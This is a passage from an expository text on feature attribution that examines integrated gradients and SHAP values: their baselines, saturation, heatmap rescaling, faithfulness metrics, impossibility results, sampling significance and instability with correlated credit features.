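A natural remedy for saturation is to measure the gradient all the way from the baseline to the input. Let x′ be the baseline and move from it to x in a straight line, so that the model receives x′ + α(x − x′) as α goes from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate

dF/dα = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) ∂F/∂x_i.

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives F(x) − F(x′) on the left and one term for each feature on the right:

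IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

These terms are the integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in the same paper. By construction, they add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, a property called completeness. In the example above, with a baseline of 0 for both features, x gets 0.993 and y gets 0.2, the same as their measured effects.

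Software replaces the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. If it used ten steps and evaluated the gradient at the end of each, x would get a score of only 0.766. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the change in output, so this error is easy to notice.

Sundararajan and colleagues stress that the scores are in units of the output and account for all of it, which matters when people use the output as a number and not only to rank cases. Their main experiment tested the order of the scores, although these properties seem to support reading them as quantities. They removed the 5,000 highest-scoring pixels, a tenth of the image, from each of 150 photographs. The class score fell further when integrated gradients chose the pixels than when plain gradients did.

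Completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions. Consider f = xy + 0.8z, with every feature equal to 1 and a baseline of 0. The integrated gradients are 0.5 for x, 0.5 for y and 0.8 for z, which add up to the output of 1.8. But removing either x or y sets the product to 0 and lowers the output by 1, while removing z lowers it by 0.8. Because the method splits the credit for the product between x and y, it ranks z first even though removing z has the smallest effect.

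Integrated gradients can overstate an input's effect when the model outputs the larger of two inputs. *IG2* (2024) notes that the smaller input stays smaller along the whole straight path, so its gradient is always zero. With inputs of 1 and 0.9 and a baseline of 0, the first input gets a score of 1 and the second gets 0. But setting the first input to 0 lowers the output only from 1 to 0.9, an effect of 0.1.

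### How the baseline changes the scores

Integrated gradients also depend on the baseline. In the two-feature example, moving the baseline from 0 to 0.5 for both features lowers the score of x from 0.993 to 0.075, because x is already on the flat part of its curve from 0.5 onwards. The score of y falls only from 0.2 to 0.1, so y now ranks first, although neither the model nor the input has changed.

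Integrated gradients always give a score of zero to a feature that equals its baseline, because the score is multiplied by x_i − x′_i. Smilkov and colleagues describe a similar problem with maps that multiply the gradient by the pixel value. If black has the value 0, such a map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier recognises the ball. Integrated gradients with an all-black baseline can't highlight it either.

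*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists all zeros, the average input, a blurred copy of the image and a random sample of training examples as common baselines. Each represents a different idea of what it means for a feature to be absent, so they need not give the same scores. This dependence doesn't make the scores meaningless, since a measured intervention effect also depends on its baseline. A score of 4 points for income can be a sensible quantity if it means "4 points compared with an average income", but it has no definite meaning without the comparison.

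In *FRInGe*, Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) try to avoid choosing a baseline image. Their method gradually changes the input until the model assigns similar probabilities to all classes, and integrates the gradient along the way. The uniform prediction replaces the black image as the definition of "no information". But the algorithm doesn't always reach a uniform prediction, and its scores add up to the change in the model's output from whatever image it reaches. That image depends on settings such as the maximum step size and how smooth the changes must be.

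### Scores from the flat part of the path

Integrated gradients include both the steep part of the path, which plain gradients miss, and the flat part. Miglani and colleagues measured how much each part contributes, using 2,500 photographs and three image classifiers. For each image, they followed the path from a zero baseline to the point where the logit had made 90 per cent of its total rise, and split the integral there.

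| | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the path needed for 90% of the rise | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Total absolute score, flat part relative to steep part | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Cosine similarity of the full scores to the steep part | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Cosine similarity of the full scores to the flat part | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

By completeness, the scores from the flat part of the path added up to only 10 per cent of the change in output, but their absolute values added up to about twice as much as those from the steep part. The first sum is small because positive and negative scores cancel. If one pixel gets 3 and another gets −2.9, they add up to only 0.1, but both look important on a map. As a result, the full scores were more like those from the flat part than those from the steep part, where the model reached its answer.

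Much of the size of integrated gradients scores comes from the flat part of the path, where the output barely moves. This damages the order of the scores less than their size, so the full ranking remains useful. Miglani and colleagues removed pixels from the top of the ranking and, separately, from the bottom, and measured the area between the two output curves. A larger area means a better ranking. On Inception-v3, the area was 0.284 for scores from the steep part of the path, 0.249 for the full scores and 0.157 for scores from the flat part. The order was the same on the other two networks.

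Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting the output along the path before trusting the scores, and comparing them with scores from the steep part alone. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) similarly argues for concentrating on the region where the output changes quickly. In one of its examples, the gradients at α = 0.02 alone were enough for a good map of what the classifier had recognised.

### What a heatmap does to size

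Most people see gradient scores as a heatmap, and the steps that turn scores into colours remove much of the information about size. Smilkov and colleagues describe the usual ones:

- Taking absolute values removes the sign. This often makes sense for photographs, where a dark ball on a bright background can have negative gradients and a bright ball on a dark background positive ones. But evidence for a class and evidence against it then look the same.
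- Clipping at the 99th percentile gives all higher scores the same colour. A few pixels have such large gradients that the map would otherwise be almost black. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, about 500 pixels end up tied for first place, so the map no longer shows which of them scored highest.
- Rescaling to the range from 0 to 1 removes the units. If the software subtracts the lowest score first, it also changes the ratios. Scores of 2, 4 and 6 become 0, 0.5 and 1.
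- Multiplying by the image makes the map sharper, but some of the sharpness may come from the picture. An edge in the photograph can appear on the map even if the scores have no edge there.

After rescaling, the brightest pixel in every image has the value 1, whether its score was 0.5 or 0.005. Brightness therefore can't be compared across images, or across classes in the same image. Sundararajan and colleagues give the same warning about their own pictures. They drew a map for each brightness level of a photograph, and the maps near full brightness, where the gradients were close to zero, looked as vivid as those at lower levels.

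Smilkov and colleagues ran into this limit when they compared the maps for two classes, such as a cat and a dog in one photograph. They rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted one from the other. A pixel looks neutral in the difference if it has the same rescaled value in both maps, even if its raw score for "cat" is ten times its raw score for "dog". A shared colour scale would avoid the problem. Martino and Tschiatschek use one to show the contributions of four successive parts of a path, so a faint map there does mean small scores.

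### Tests that use the size of the scores

Researchers usually evaluate these maps by deleting pixels in order of their scores, or by restoring them in that order to a blurred image. These tests can't validate the sizes of the scores. Walker, Simon and colleagues prove in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* that adding the same constant to every score leaves the results unchanged, because the pixels stay in the same order. When they added up to half the maximum score to every pixel's score for photographs and satellite images, the results of five standard measures didn't change. *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating* (2023) makes the same criticism of tests that remove features and retrain or rerun the model.

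Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference between ranking and quantity with the model 2x₁ + x₂, where both inputs are 1. Scores of 2 and 1 are right, but scores of 100 and 1 would do equally well on a deletion test because they rank the inputs the same way. Their proportionality test can distinguish the two sets of scores. It removes inputs that hold equal shares of the total score, from the top of the ranking and from the bottom. Repeating this for every share from 0 to 100 per cent gives one curve for each end of the ranking, and the area between the curves is the overall measure.

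In Wang and colleagues' experiment on VGG16, integrated gradients ranked the pixels better than gradients multiplied by the input, but its scores were not significantly more proportional to the pixels' effects on the output. They attribute this to completeness, which guarantees that the scores for all the pixels add up to the change in output, but not that the scores for a smaller group add up to that group's effect.

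Even a perfect result on this test doesn't justify reading the scores as ratios. For f = xy with both inputs equal to 1, each input gets half the total score, and removing either one lowers the output from 1 to 0. The function passes the test because equal scores match equal changes, even though removing an input with half the score eliminates the entire output.

Walker and colleagues propose a different test, Magnitude Aligned Scoring. They restore pixels to a blurred image, starting with the highest scores, and track two curves: the probability of the class, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the share of the total absolute score restored so far. The measure is the average height of the first curve minus the average gap between the two. On a photograph of a warplane, scores from the steep part of the path did slightly better than guided backpropagation on order alone (0.992 against 0.975),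 but their gap was larger (0.183 against 0.067), so they scored lower on the combined measure (0.809 against 0.908).

That result deserves some caution because it involves guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals. Wang and colleagues note that this method does poorly on checks of whether a map depends on the model it is supposed to explain. The measure also favours concentrated scores. If either of two features is enough for the full output, giving all the score to one of them leaves no gap, while dividing it equally leaves a gap of 0.5 after the first feature is restored. Yet the equal division seems to describe the model better.

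Martino and Tschiatschek compared twelve methods on six image classifiers with both kinds of test. The table shows four of the methods on Inception-v3, and higher numbers are better.

| Method | Insertion (order only) | Magnitude-aligned insertion (order and size) |
|---|---|---|
| BlurIG | 0.758 | 0.735 |
| FRInGe | 0.709 | 0.761 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.690 | 0.660 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.647 | 0.673 |

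BlurIG, which integrates gradients while sharpening a blurred image, scored best when only the order of the attributions counted, and FRInGe scored best once their size counted. SmoothGrad and plain integrated gradients also changed places. Martino and Tschiatschek point out that BlurIG may have had an advantage on order because the test blurs images in much the same way as the method does.

For text, *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) replaces the removal of whole words with soft perturbation. It sets each number in a token's vector to zero with a probability equal to the token's score, so a token scored 0.8 loses about 80 per cent of its vector and one scored 0.4 loses about 40 per cent. It then measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls. A companion test keeps each number with that same probability and measures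 how much of the prediction remains.

Each test was judged by how often it rated real attribution scores above random ones, across five attribution methods and four datasets. The soft version of the deletion test did so 52.9 per cent of the time, against 39.4 per cent for the ordinary version. The figures for the companion test were 46.2 and 34.9 per cent. The soft versions did better in 16 of 18 comparisons, but even the better of the two rated real scores above random ones only slightly more than half the time. The soft versions may also reward scores for being large. A method that gave every token a score near 1 would do well on both, because it would delete almost everything in the deletion test and keep almost everything in the companion test.

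### Why complete scores can fail for small changes

These tests remove features or replace them with a baseline. An applicant may have a more local question, such as whether earning a little more would raise her rating. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of methods can do no better than guessing on such questions.

The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's score depends only on its own function. The theorem also requires the baseline to put some weight outside the small interval around the input that the question concerns, as an all-zero baseline normally does. Finally, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside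 the interval with simple straight-line pieces outside it, as neural networks of moderate size are.

Suppose a loan applicant's rating depends only on income, she earns 50,000 dollars and the baseline is 30,000. Completeness requires the score for income to equal the rating at 50,000 minus the rating at 30,000. In model A, the rating rises from 65 to 75 as income goes from 45,000 to 55,000. In model B, it falls from 75 to 65 over that range. Both models are piecewise linear, and both give a rating of 70 to the applicant and 66 at the baseline. Income therefore gets a score of 4 in both, although a small raise would increase the applicant's rating in model A and lower it in model B.

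The reverse also happens. A third model could match A everywhere between 45,000 and 55,000 dollars but output 74 at the baseline. Its score for income would be −4, even though it responds to small changes exactly as A does.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that such models exist for any pair of local behaviours and any score. A user who sees only the score can't tell the two models apart, so she is as likely to mistake B for A as she is to recognise A correctly. In the worst case, her chance of recognising A and her chance of recognising B therefore add up to at most 1, which she could also achieve by tossing a coin.

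Integrated gradients and SHAP values meet the theorem's two requirements, and the theorem limits what a user can infer from them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* instead summarises the theorem as showing that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

A worst-case theorem might matter little if such models were rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also considered an average case, using curves of the form axⁿ − x with the coefficient a drawn from a normal distribution. For an input of 1 and suitable baselines, the sign of a complete and linear score differed from the sign of the true local slope between 25 and 50 per cent of the time.

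They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 test examples per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and recorded whether increasing it raised the output more than decreasing it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. In almost all cases, integrated gradients and SHAP values predicted these outcomes about as well as guessing. The choice of baseline affected the results for integrated gradients, but neither of the two baselines was reliable. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better on the tabular data, where the trained models may have been simple enough for the local slope to hold across the whole interval. On images, no method did much better than chance.

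Plain gradients have this advantage because, for a small enough change, the gradient is correct by definition and doesn't depend on a distant baseline. But nobody knows in advance how small the change must be for a particular network. Linear models are an exception, because their slope never changes and all of these methods recover it.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then running the model on inputs that answer it. To check whether a model uses a feature at all near a given input, one can try n random values of the feature and see whether the output changes. This never raises a false alarm. If the model does use the feature, the test detects it with a probability of at least

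1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

where ε is the smallest change in output that matters, δ is the range over which the feature varies and L is the steepest slope the model can have. With a slope of at most 1, a range of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.01, five runs give a detection probability of 92 per cent.

The number of model runs needed rises exponentially when features can vary together. For ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a detection probability above 90 per cent takes roughly 20,000 runs. To answer the applicant's question of how another 1,000 dollars of income would change her rating, the bank needs only two runs, one with her actual income and one with the higher income.

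## SHAP values for one prediction of one model

SHAP values, like integrated gradients, compare an input with a baseline and divide the difference in output among the features. They can be computed just by running the model on chosen inputs, without gradients, so they also work for decision trees, whose output changes in steps. They apply the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a team's winnings among players who may achieve more together than separately.

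### Averaging over orderings

Suppose a bank's model uses only income and debt, and rates the average applicant 60 and a particular applicant 70. With her income and an average debt, the rating would be 64. With her debt and an average income, it would be 61. If we enter her income first and her debt second, income adds 4 points and debt adds 6. In the opposite order, debt adds 1 point and income adds 9. Each feature's SHAP value is the average of what it adds in the two orders, which is 6.5 points for income and 3.5 for debt.

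For a set D of d features, the SHAP value of feature i is

φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ D∖{i}} [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

Here v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known, and the fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The values satisfy completeness.

The size of a SHAP value therefore has an exact meaning. Income's 6.5 points are its average contribution over the two orderings. Its intervention effect is larger, at 9 points, because replacing her income with the average lowers the rating from 70 to 61. Replacing her debt has an effect of 6. The two effects add up to 15, more than the 10 points to be shared out, because 5 points appear only when both features are present and so count towards both effects. SHAP gives each feature half of those 5 points.

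If features don't interact, the two quantities are equal. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) shows that in a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value of feature i is β_i(x_i − E[X_i]), its coefficient times its difference from the average. Replacing the feature with its average lowers the prediction by the same amount, so all five readings in the first section's table are correct for such a model.

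Users often justify SHAP by its axioms. The Shapley value is the only division of the total that gives equal scores to features that always contribute equally (symmetry), gives zero to features that never contribute (dummy), and gives the sum of two games the sum of their scores (additivity). Kumar and colleagues point out that game theorists have called additivity "mathematically convenient" and less innocuous than the other axioms. Without it, one could give zero to features that never contribute and divide the total equally among the rest. The loan applicant's scores of 4, 2 and 1.9 would then all become 2.63. So even the ranking depends on an axiom with no obvious connection to what people want from an explanation.

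### When either feature is enough, or both are needed

The table below shows three small models in which every input is 1 and the baseline is 0.

| Model | Feature | Effect of adding it to the baseline | SHAP value | Effect of removing it from the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ OR x₂ | x₁ or x₂ | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| x₁ AND x₂ | x₁ or x₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (x₁ OR x₂) + 0.4x₃ | x₁ or x₂ | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
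| | x₃ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In the OR model, the feature added first contributes 1 and the second contributes 0. In the AND model, the first contributes 0 and the second contributes 1. Averaged over both orders, each feature scores 0.5 in both models. Someone who sees only the scores can't tell whether removing one feature would leave the output unchanged or eliminate it. Rescaling the scores can't help, because the same score corresponds to both effects.

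In the third model, SHAP ranks x₁ and x₂ above x₃, but x₃ is the only feature whose removal on its own changes the output. The ranking still identifies the pair whose removal has the largest effect, because removing x₁ and x₂ together lowers the output by 1, more than removing x₃ with either of them.

Kumar and colleagues take a similar case from Lipton's philosophical discussion of explanation. A beetle grows long wings if it has at least one of two mutations and lives at a certain temperature. People tend to cite the temperature, because it is necessary and neither mutation is. Kumar and colleagues argue that dividing the outcome among the three causes conflicts with this preference. For a beetle with both mutations and a baseline of 0, however, the SHAP values are 2/3 for temperature and 1/6 for each mutation, so their order matches the preference. Only the sizes are misleading, since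 each mutation gets a quarter of temperature's score although removing it alone would change nothing.

Another of their examples is a model that multiplies its inputs, which are independent and have an average of zero. Every feature then gets the same SHAP value, f(x)/d, however much the inputs differ. With inputs of 10, 1 and 1, the output is 10 and each feature gets 3.33. Equal scores make sense for removing an input, because replacing any one of them with its average of zero lowers the output to zero. But they don't show how smaller changes affect the output. Adding 1 to the first input raises the output to 11, while adding 1 to the second raises it to 20.

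Even the sign of a SHAP value can mislead someone who wants to change the outcome. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with one input, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², whose output averages 0 over the population. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, which is the model's maximum, so raising x would lower the output. But their SHAP value is also 2, and they might infer from the positive score that raising x would help. Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem, described in the previous section, shows that this problem is general.

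### What stands in for an absent feature

The loan example used the average applicant to fill in unknown features. SHAP software usually averages over many possible replacements, and there are two common ways of choosing them. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, define them as

- marginal (or interventional): v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], and
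- conditional (or observational): v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

If only the applicant's income is known, the marginal version combines it with the debts of randomly chosen applicants, whatever they earn. The conditional version uses only the debts of applicants with the same income. The original definition of SHAP values is conditional, but Kumar and colleagues note that KernelSHAP, the standard algorithm for arbitrary models, draws its samples from the marginal distribution.

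The versions disagree when features are correlated. Suppose A and B are independent, each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the model outputs A × B. A third feature, C, is always equal to B, but the model ignores it. When all three are +1, the scores are:

| Version | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Conditional, with C left off the list of features | 0.50 | 0.50 | – |

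The conditional version gives C a positive score because knowing C is as good as knowing B. An auditor may want this, for example to find out whether a postcode carries information about race. But listing C as a feature also changes the ratio of A's score to B's from 1 to 4, though the model behaves the same. B and C together score 0.33, less than B scored before C was listed. Kumar and colleagues derive this effect for any duplicated feature and warn that if B is a sensitive attribute and C a perfect stand-in for it, two fairness audits of the same model could produce different numbers. The conditional version also requires estimating how the features depend on each other, for up to 2^d subsets.

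The marginal version avoids these problems by running the model on combinations of inputs that never occur. If a model uses two quantities and their product as three separate inputs, replacing one while keeping the others produces an impossible case. The model was not trained on such cases, yet its output on them affects the score. Slack and others, cited by Kumar and colleagues, exploited this by building models that discriminated against real people but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP uses, so that the explanations looked fair.

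The marginal version seems better for predicting the effect of changing one input while leaving the others alone, because it never credits a feature that the model ignores. However, changing one input alone may also produce a person who doesn't exist, for example if an applicant is given an average income but keeps her unusually large mortgage.

### Features that are irrelevant to a prediction

A series of papers from 2023 onwards argues, more radically, that SHAP values are misleading even when computed exactly. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) set out to compare the output of the SHAP software with exact Shapley values, using classifiers simple enough for exact calculation, and found that the two almost never ranked the features in the same order. They then noticed that the exact values also conflicted with a definition of relevance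 from logic.

A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing them at their current values guarantees that prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is irreducible if no feature can be dropped from it without losing the guarantee. A feature is relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one irreducible sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) prove that, equivalently, a feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of features that can be changed to flip the prediction.

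Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) prove in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* that, for every number of features from four up, some models and inputs give an irrelevant feature the largest absolute Shapley value. Their four-feature example outputs 1 if x₄ is 1 and exactly two of the other three features are 1, and 0 otherwise, so it outputs 0 when all four features are 1.

| Feature | Shapley value | Intervention effect of setting it to 0 | Relevant? |
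|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ (each) | −0.12 | −1 | Yes |
| x₄ | 0.17 | 0 | No |

When x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all 1, the output is 0 whatever x₄ is, so x₄ is irrelevant. It still gets the largest score because the scores also depend on the model's output at other inputs. If all 16 inputs are equally likely, the average output is 3/16, and learning that x₄ is 1 doubles it to 3/8, even though the actual output is 0. Replacing the average over all inputs with a baseline of 0 makes the mismatch between score and relevance worse, with scores of −0.083 for each of the first three features and 0.25 for x₄.

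The proof doesn't show how common such cases are. In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. For at least one of the 16 possible inputs, an irrelevant feature came first in 1.9 per cent of the functions and had a larger absolute score than some relevant feature in 61.7 per cent. Out of about a million combinations of function and input, an irrelevant feature came first in 0.16 per cent and outranked a relevant one in at most 10 per cent.

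The second problem also occurs in published models. Huang and Marques-Silva found it for 19.7 per cent of possible inputs to a decision tree for medical diagnosis and 16.8 per cent of inputs to a tree that predicts whether fruit is ripe. In decision diagrams they built from five public datasets, the share ranged from 11.5 to 33.3 per cent.

One reply is that relevance concerns which features guarantee the prediction, while a Shapley value measures how much a feature shifts the expected output. A feature can shift the output away from the prediction but be outweighed by the others. For one patient in the diagnosis tree, the absence of petechiae (small red spots on the skin) had a score of −0.143, while vomiting status and place of residence scored 0.045 each. Age together with either vomiting status or place of residence guaranteed the prediction, so petechiae were irrelevant. A doctor might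 still want to know that their absence counted against the prediction.

Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence because an irrelevant feature is never needed to keep a prediction or to change it. But opposing evidence seems to explain much of the conflict, since in their own counts the share of affected functions drops from 61.7 to 11.6 per cent when the irrelevant feature must have the same sign as the relevant one it outranks. Comparing scores only with others of the same sign would therefore avoid many, but not all, of the wrong orderings.

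Relevance doesn't measure intervention effects either. In the OR model, both features are relevant because each is sufficient alone, but removing just one doesn't change the prediction. And because relevance is a yes-or-no property, it can show that a ranking is wrong but not how large the attributions should be.

A second reply, drawn from the critics' later work, is to keep the Shapley formula but change v. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) traces the conflict to the usual choice of v, the expected output, and proposes alternatives. *The Explanation Game* (2025) describes one that depends only on whether a set of features is sufficient. If v(S) is 1 for sufficient sets and 0 for all others, the first three features in the four-feature example each get 1/3 and x₄ gets 0. According to *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), corrected scores should be zero for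 all irrelevant features and no others.

This corrects some orderings, but the sizes of the scores still aren't useful. For (x₁ OR x₂) + 0.4x₃ with all inputs equal to 1, guaranteeing the output of 1.4 requires x₃ and either x₁ or x₂. The new scores are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, which correctly puts x₃ first, but they would be the same if the coefficient of x₃ were 0.001. Every feature in the OR and AND models still scores 0.5, so the new scores don't distinguish redundant features from jointly necessary ones.

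The new scores are also hard to compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) likewise recommends changing the game instead of abandoning the Shapley value, but it notes that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classes of classifier. Unless P = NP, no fast general method can give a score of zero to exactly the irrelevant features.

### Which ranks are secure against sampling error

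Exact SHAP values are impractical to compute for most models. Twenty features have about a million subsets, and v has to be estimated for each. A common shortcut, Shapley Sampling, draws random orderings of the features and averages each feature's contribution over them. KernelSHAP estimates all the values at once with a regression. Both methods give slightly different scores each time they run, so features with similar scores can swap ranks even when the model and the input stay the same.

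Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, developed tests for whether such a ranking is secure. In the simplest case, where the runner-up is the only serious rival, the top feature i is secure against the runner-up j if

(φ̂_i − φ̂_j) / √(σ_i²/n_i + σ_j²/n_j) > z_{1−α/2}.

The numerator is the gap between the estimated scores, σ is the standard deviation of one sampled contribution, n is the number of samples, and α is the accepted risk of error. The cut-off is 1.96 for a risk of 5 per cent. A one-sided comparison of two features chosen in advance would use 1.64, but here the same sample determines which feature ranks first, so a feature overestimated by chance is more likely to be at the top. If features have different variances, a lower-ranked but noisier feature may be the hardest to rule out as the true top feature, so the full test compares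 the top feature with every other feature.

One version, the rank test, compares the first feature with all those below it, then the second with all those below it, and so on until a comparison fails. If it stops after K successes, the order of the top K is correct with probability at least 1 − α. The other version, the set test, compares each of the top K features with each feature outside the top K, ignoring the order within the group. Both guarantees assume that the estimates are independent, unbiased and normally distributed with known variances. KernelSHAP slightly violates independence because it uses the same samples for every feature.

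Goldwasser and Hooker tried the tests on neural networks trained on five datasets. They computed SHAP values 50 times for each of 30 inputs per dataset. The error rate stayed within the accepted rate for every input, even with KernelSHAP. But many rankings were insecure. On the German Credit data, which describe loan applicants with 20 features, the median number of secure ranks was one at an accepted error rate of 10 per cent and two at 20 per cent. At 5 per cent, even the top rank was insecure for more than a quarter of the applicants.

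More samples help, but close scores need a great many. Solving the inequality for equal sample sizes gives

n = (z_{1−α/2} / (φ̂_i − φ̂_j))² (σ_i² + σ_j²).

If both standard deviations are 0.5, telling apart two scores that differ by 0.1 takes about 190 samples per feature at a 5 per cent risk of error, and a difference of 0.01 takes about 19,000. Goldwasser and Hooker's algorithm StableSHAP therefore resamples only the features whose order is in doubt.

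In one example, the algorithm's task was to find a secure top five for one person in the Adult dataset, which uses census records to predict who has a high income. Marital status led by such a wide margin that a reader could be confident it came first after the initial 100 samples, but the order of some other high-ranking features was still in doubt. The algorithm concentrated its further sampling on those features, down to capital gain, the first to miss the top five. It mostly ignored the order further down, except for occupation, whose sampled contributions varied so much that 100 of them sometimes couldn't rule out a place in the top five.

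A second algorithm, SPRT-SHAP, adds samples to KernelSHAP until the ranking passes a stricter test. It confirmed the top-five set on all five datasets at risks of both 10 and 20 per cent, but confirmed the order of those five features in only one of these ten cases. If we consider only sampling error, the top-k set is thus much easier to justify than the full order.

Goldwasser and Hooker also adapted the method to LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the outputs at randomly generated points near the input. Errors again stayed within the accepted rate and were at most 2 per cent on four of the five datasets. On two datasets, including the census data, the procedure couldn't determine the top five features within its limit of 100,000 samples.

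These guarantees concern the order of the exact scores for one fixed model. Retraining the model can change that order, and even a guaranteed order can differ from the order of the intervention effects, as in the example of (x₁ OR x₂) + 0.4x₃.

### From one prediction to a global score

Users often want to know which features matter to the model's predictions in general. For this, the SHAP software averages the absolute value of each feature's score over every person in the training data. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten developers who use interpretability tools, and all ten relied on such global scores somewhere in their work.

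Taking absolute values removes the direction, so a feature that raises half the predictions by 2 and lowers the other half by 2 gets the same global score as one that raises them all by 2. Averaging then removes the distinction between a large effect on a few people and a small effect on everyone. A score of 10 for 5 per cent of applicants and zero for the rest averages 0.5, as does a score of 0.5 for every applicant.

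Okeson and colleagues found this pattern in their own model of the census data. Capital gain ranked third, with an average absolute SHAP value of 0.73, compared with 0.43 for hours worked per week. But hours worked was among the three most important features for 34 per cent of people, and capital gain for 20 per cent. Which feature matters more depends on whether we measure total influence or the number of people affected.

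Capital loss ranked only eighth by average but second by range, the gap between its highest and lowest SHAP values, because a few people had unusually large losses. An auditor who checked only the top five features by average would have missed one with some of the largest effects on individuals. Okeson and colleagues suggest comparing several summaries, including the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles, which ignores extreme cases. In a model of mortality risk, red and white blood cell counts both had a large full range, but only the white cell count ranked highly on the percentile range.

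A model can still depend on a feature whose average is small. Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed a model of two features whose data points all lie on a ring. The output clearly changes with the first feature, yet that feature's marginal SHAP value is zero at every data point, because marginal SHAP also uses the model's outputs off the ring, where no data exist. The researchers chose those outputs to cancel the feature's contributions.

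Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing and averaging the SHAP values. This breaks the links between features and spreads the test points over every combination of values. They prove that if the average is then close to zero, dropping the feature has little effect on the predictions over those combinations. The result holds for KernelSHAP's output even when it approximates the exact values poorly. However, the average now includes people who couldn't exist, so a feature can get a high global score because of the model's predictions for them.

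## SHAP rankings of correlated features in a credit model

When a lender retrains a credit model with a new random seed (the number that fixes the training run's random choices), the new model is usually about as accurate as the old one. The SHAP ranking can still change, especially between features that carry much the same information. Income and debt-to-income ratio are such a pair, because income is the denominator of the ratio. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, put the magnitude of their correlation in lending data at about 0.7 to 0.85.

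Suppose both features are on a common scale, where the average applicant has 0 and higher numbers are better for the applicant. One seed produces model A and another produces model B:

- A: rating = 60 + 8 × income + 2 × debt ratio
- B: rating = 60 + 2 × income + 8 × debt ratio

An applicant one unit below average on both features gets a score of 50 from either model. Her SHAP values are −8 for income and −2 for the debt ratio in model A, and −2 for income and −8 for the debt ratio in model B. Most applicants get similar scores from the two models because the features usually move together, so the models would be nearly equal in accuracy.

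### Why the first split can take most of the credit

Gradient boosting adds decision trees one at a time and fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. Suppose the outcome is income plus debt ratio, so the two are equally useful, and their correlation is 0.85. If the first step fits income alone as well as possible, it explains 92.5 per cent of the variance in the outcome, because income also predicts most of what the debt ratio would have contributed. That leaves 7.5 per cent for the debt ratio. If the first step had used the debt ratio instead, the shares would have been reversed.

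Real boosting programs usually apply only a fraction of each tree's correction, which gives later trees more chances to split on the debt ratio. But *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) proposes that whichever feature gets slightly more of the early splits gains a growing advantage across thousands of trees, and reports experiments that support this. Giving each tree only a random subset of the features reduces the advantage but doesn't remove it.

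Caraker and colleagues turn the idea into a formula. With T trees and a correlation of ρ, the feature that the model splits on first gets T/(2 − ρ²) splits and its partner gets (1 − ρ²)T/(2 − ρ²). Dividing one by the other gives a ratio of

1/(1 − ρ²),

which is about 2.0 at a correlation of 0.7 and 3.6 at 0.85. With 100 trees and a correlation of 0.85, income would get about 78 splits and the debt ratio 22.

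The formula rests on two axioms. The first is that a feature's score is proportional to the number of splits that use it. The second gives the pair of split counts, which come from an informal argument about normally distributed features and assume that a split captures all of a feature's signal. But a single split only sorts people into high and low, which preserves at most 2/π, or 64 per cent, of a normal feature's variance. Caraker and colleagues therefore corrected the ratio to 1/(1 − αρ²), where α is the share of the signal a split captures. An α of about 0.60 fitted trees with one split each, which lowers the ratio to 1.4 at a correlation of 0.7 and 1.8 at 0.85.

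They also counted splits in models trained with XGBoost, a popular boosting program, on simulated data with groups of five correlated features. The table shows how many times as many splits the leading feature got as the others in its group.

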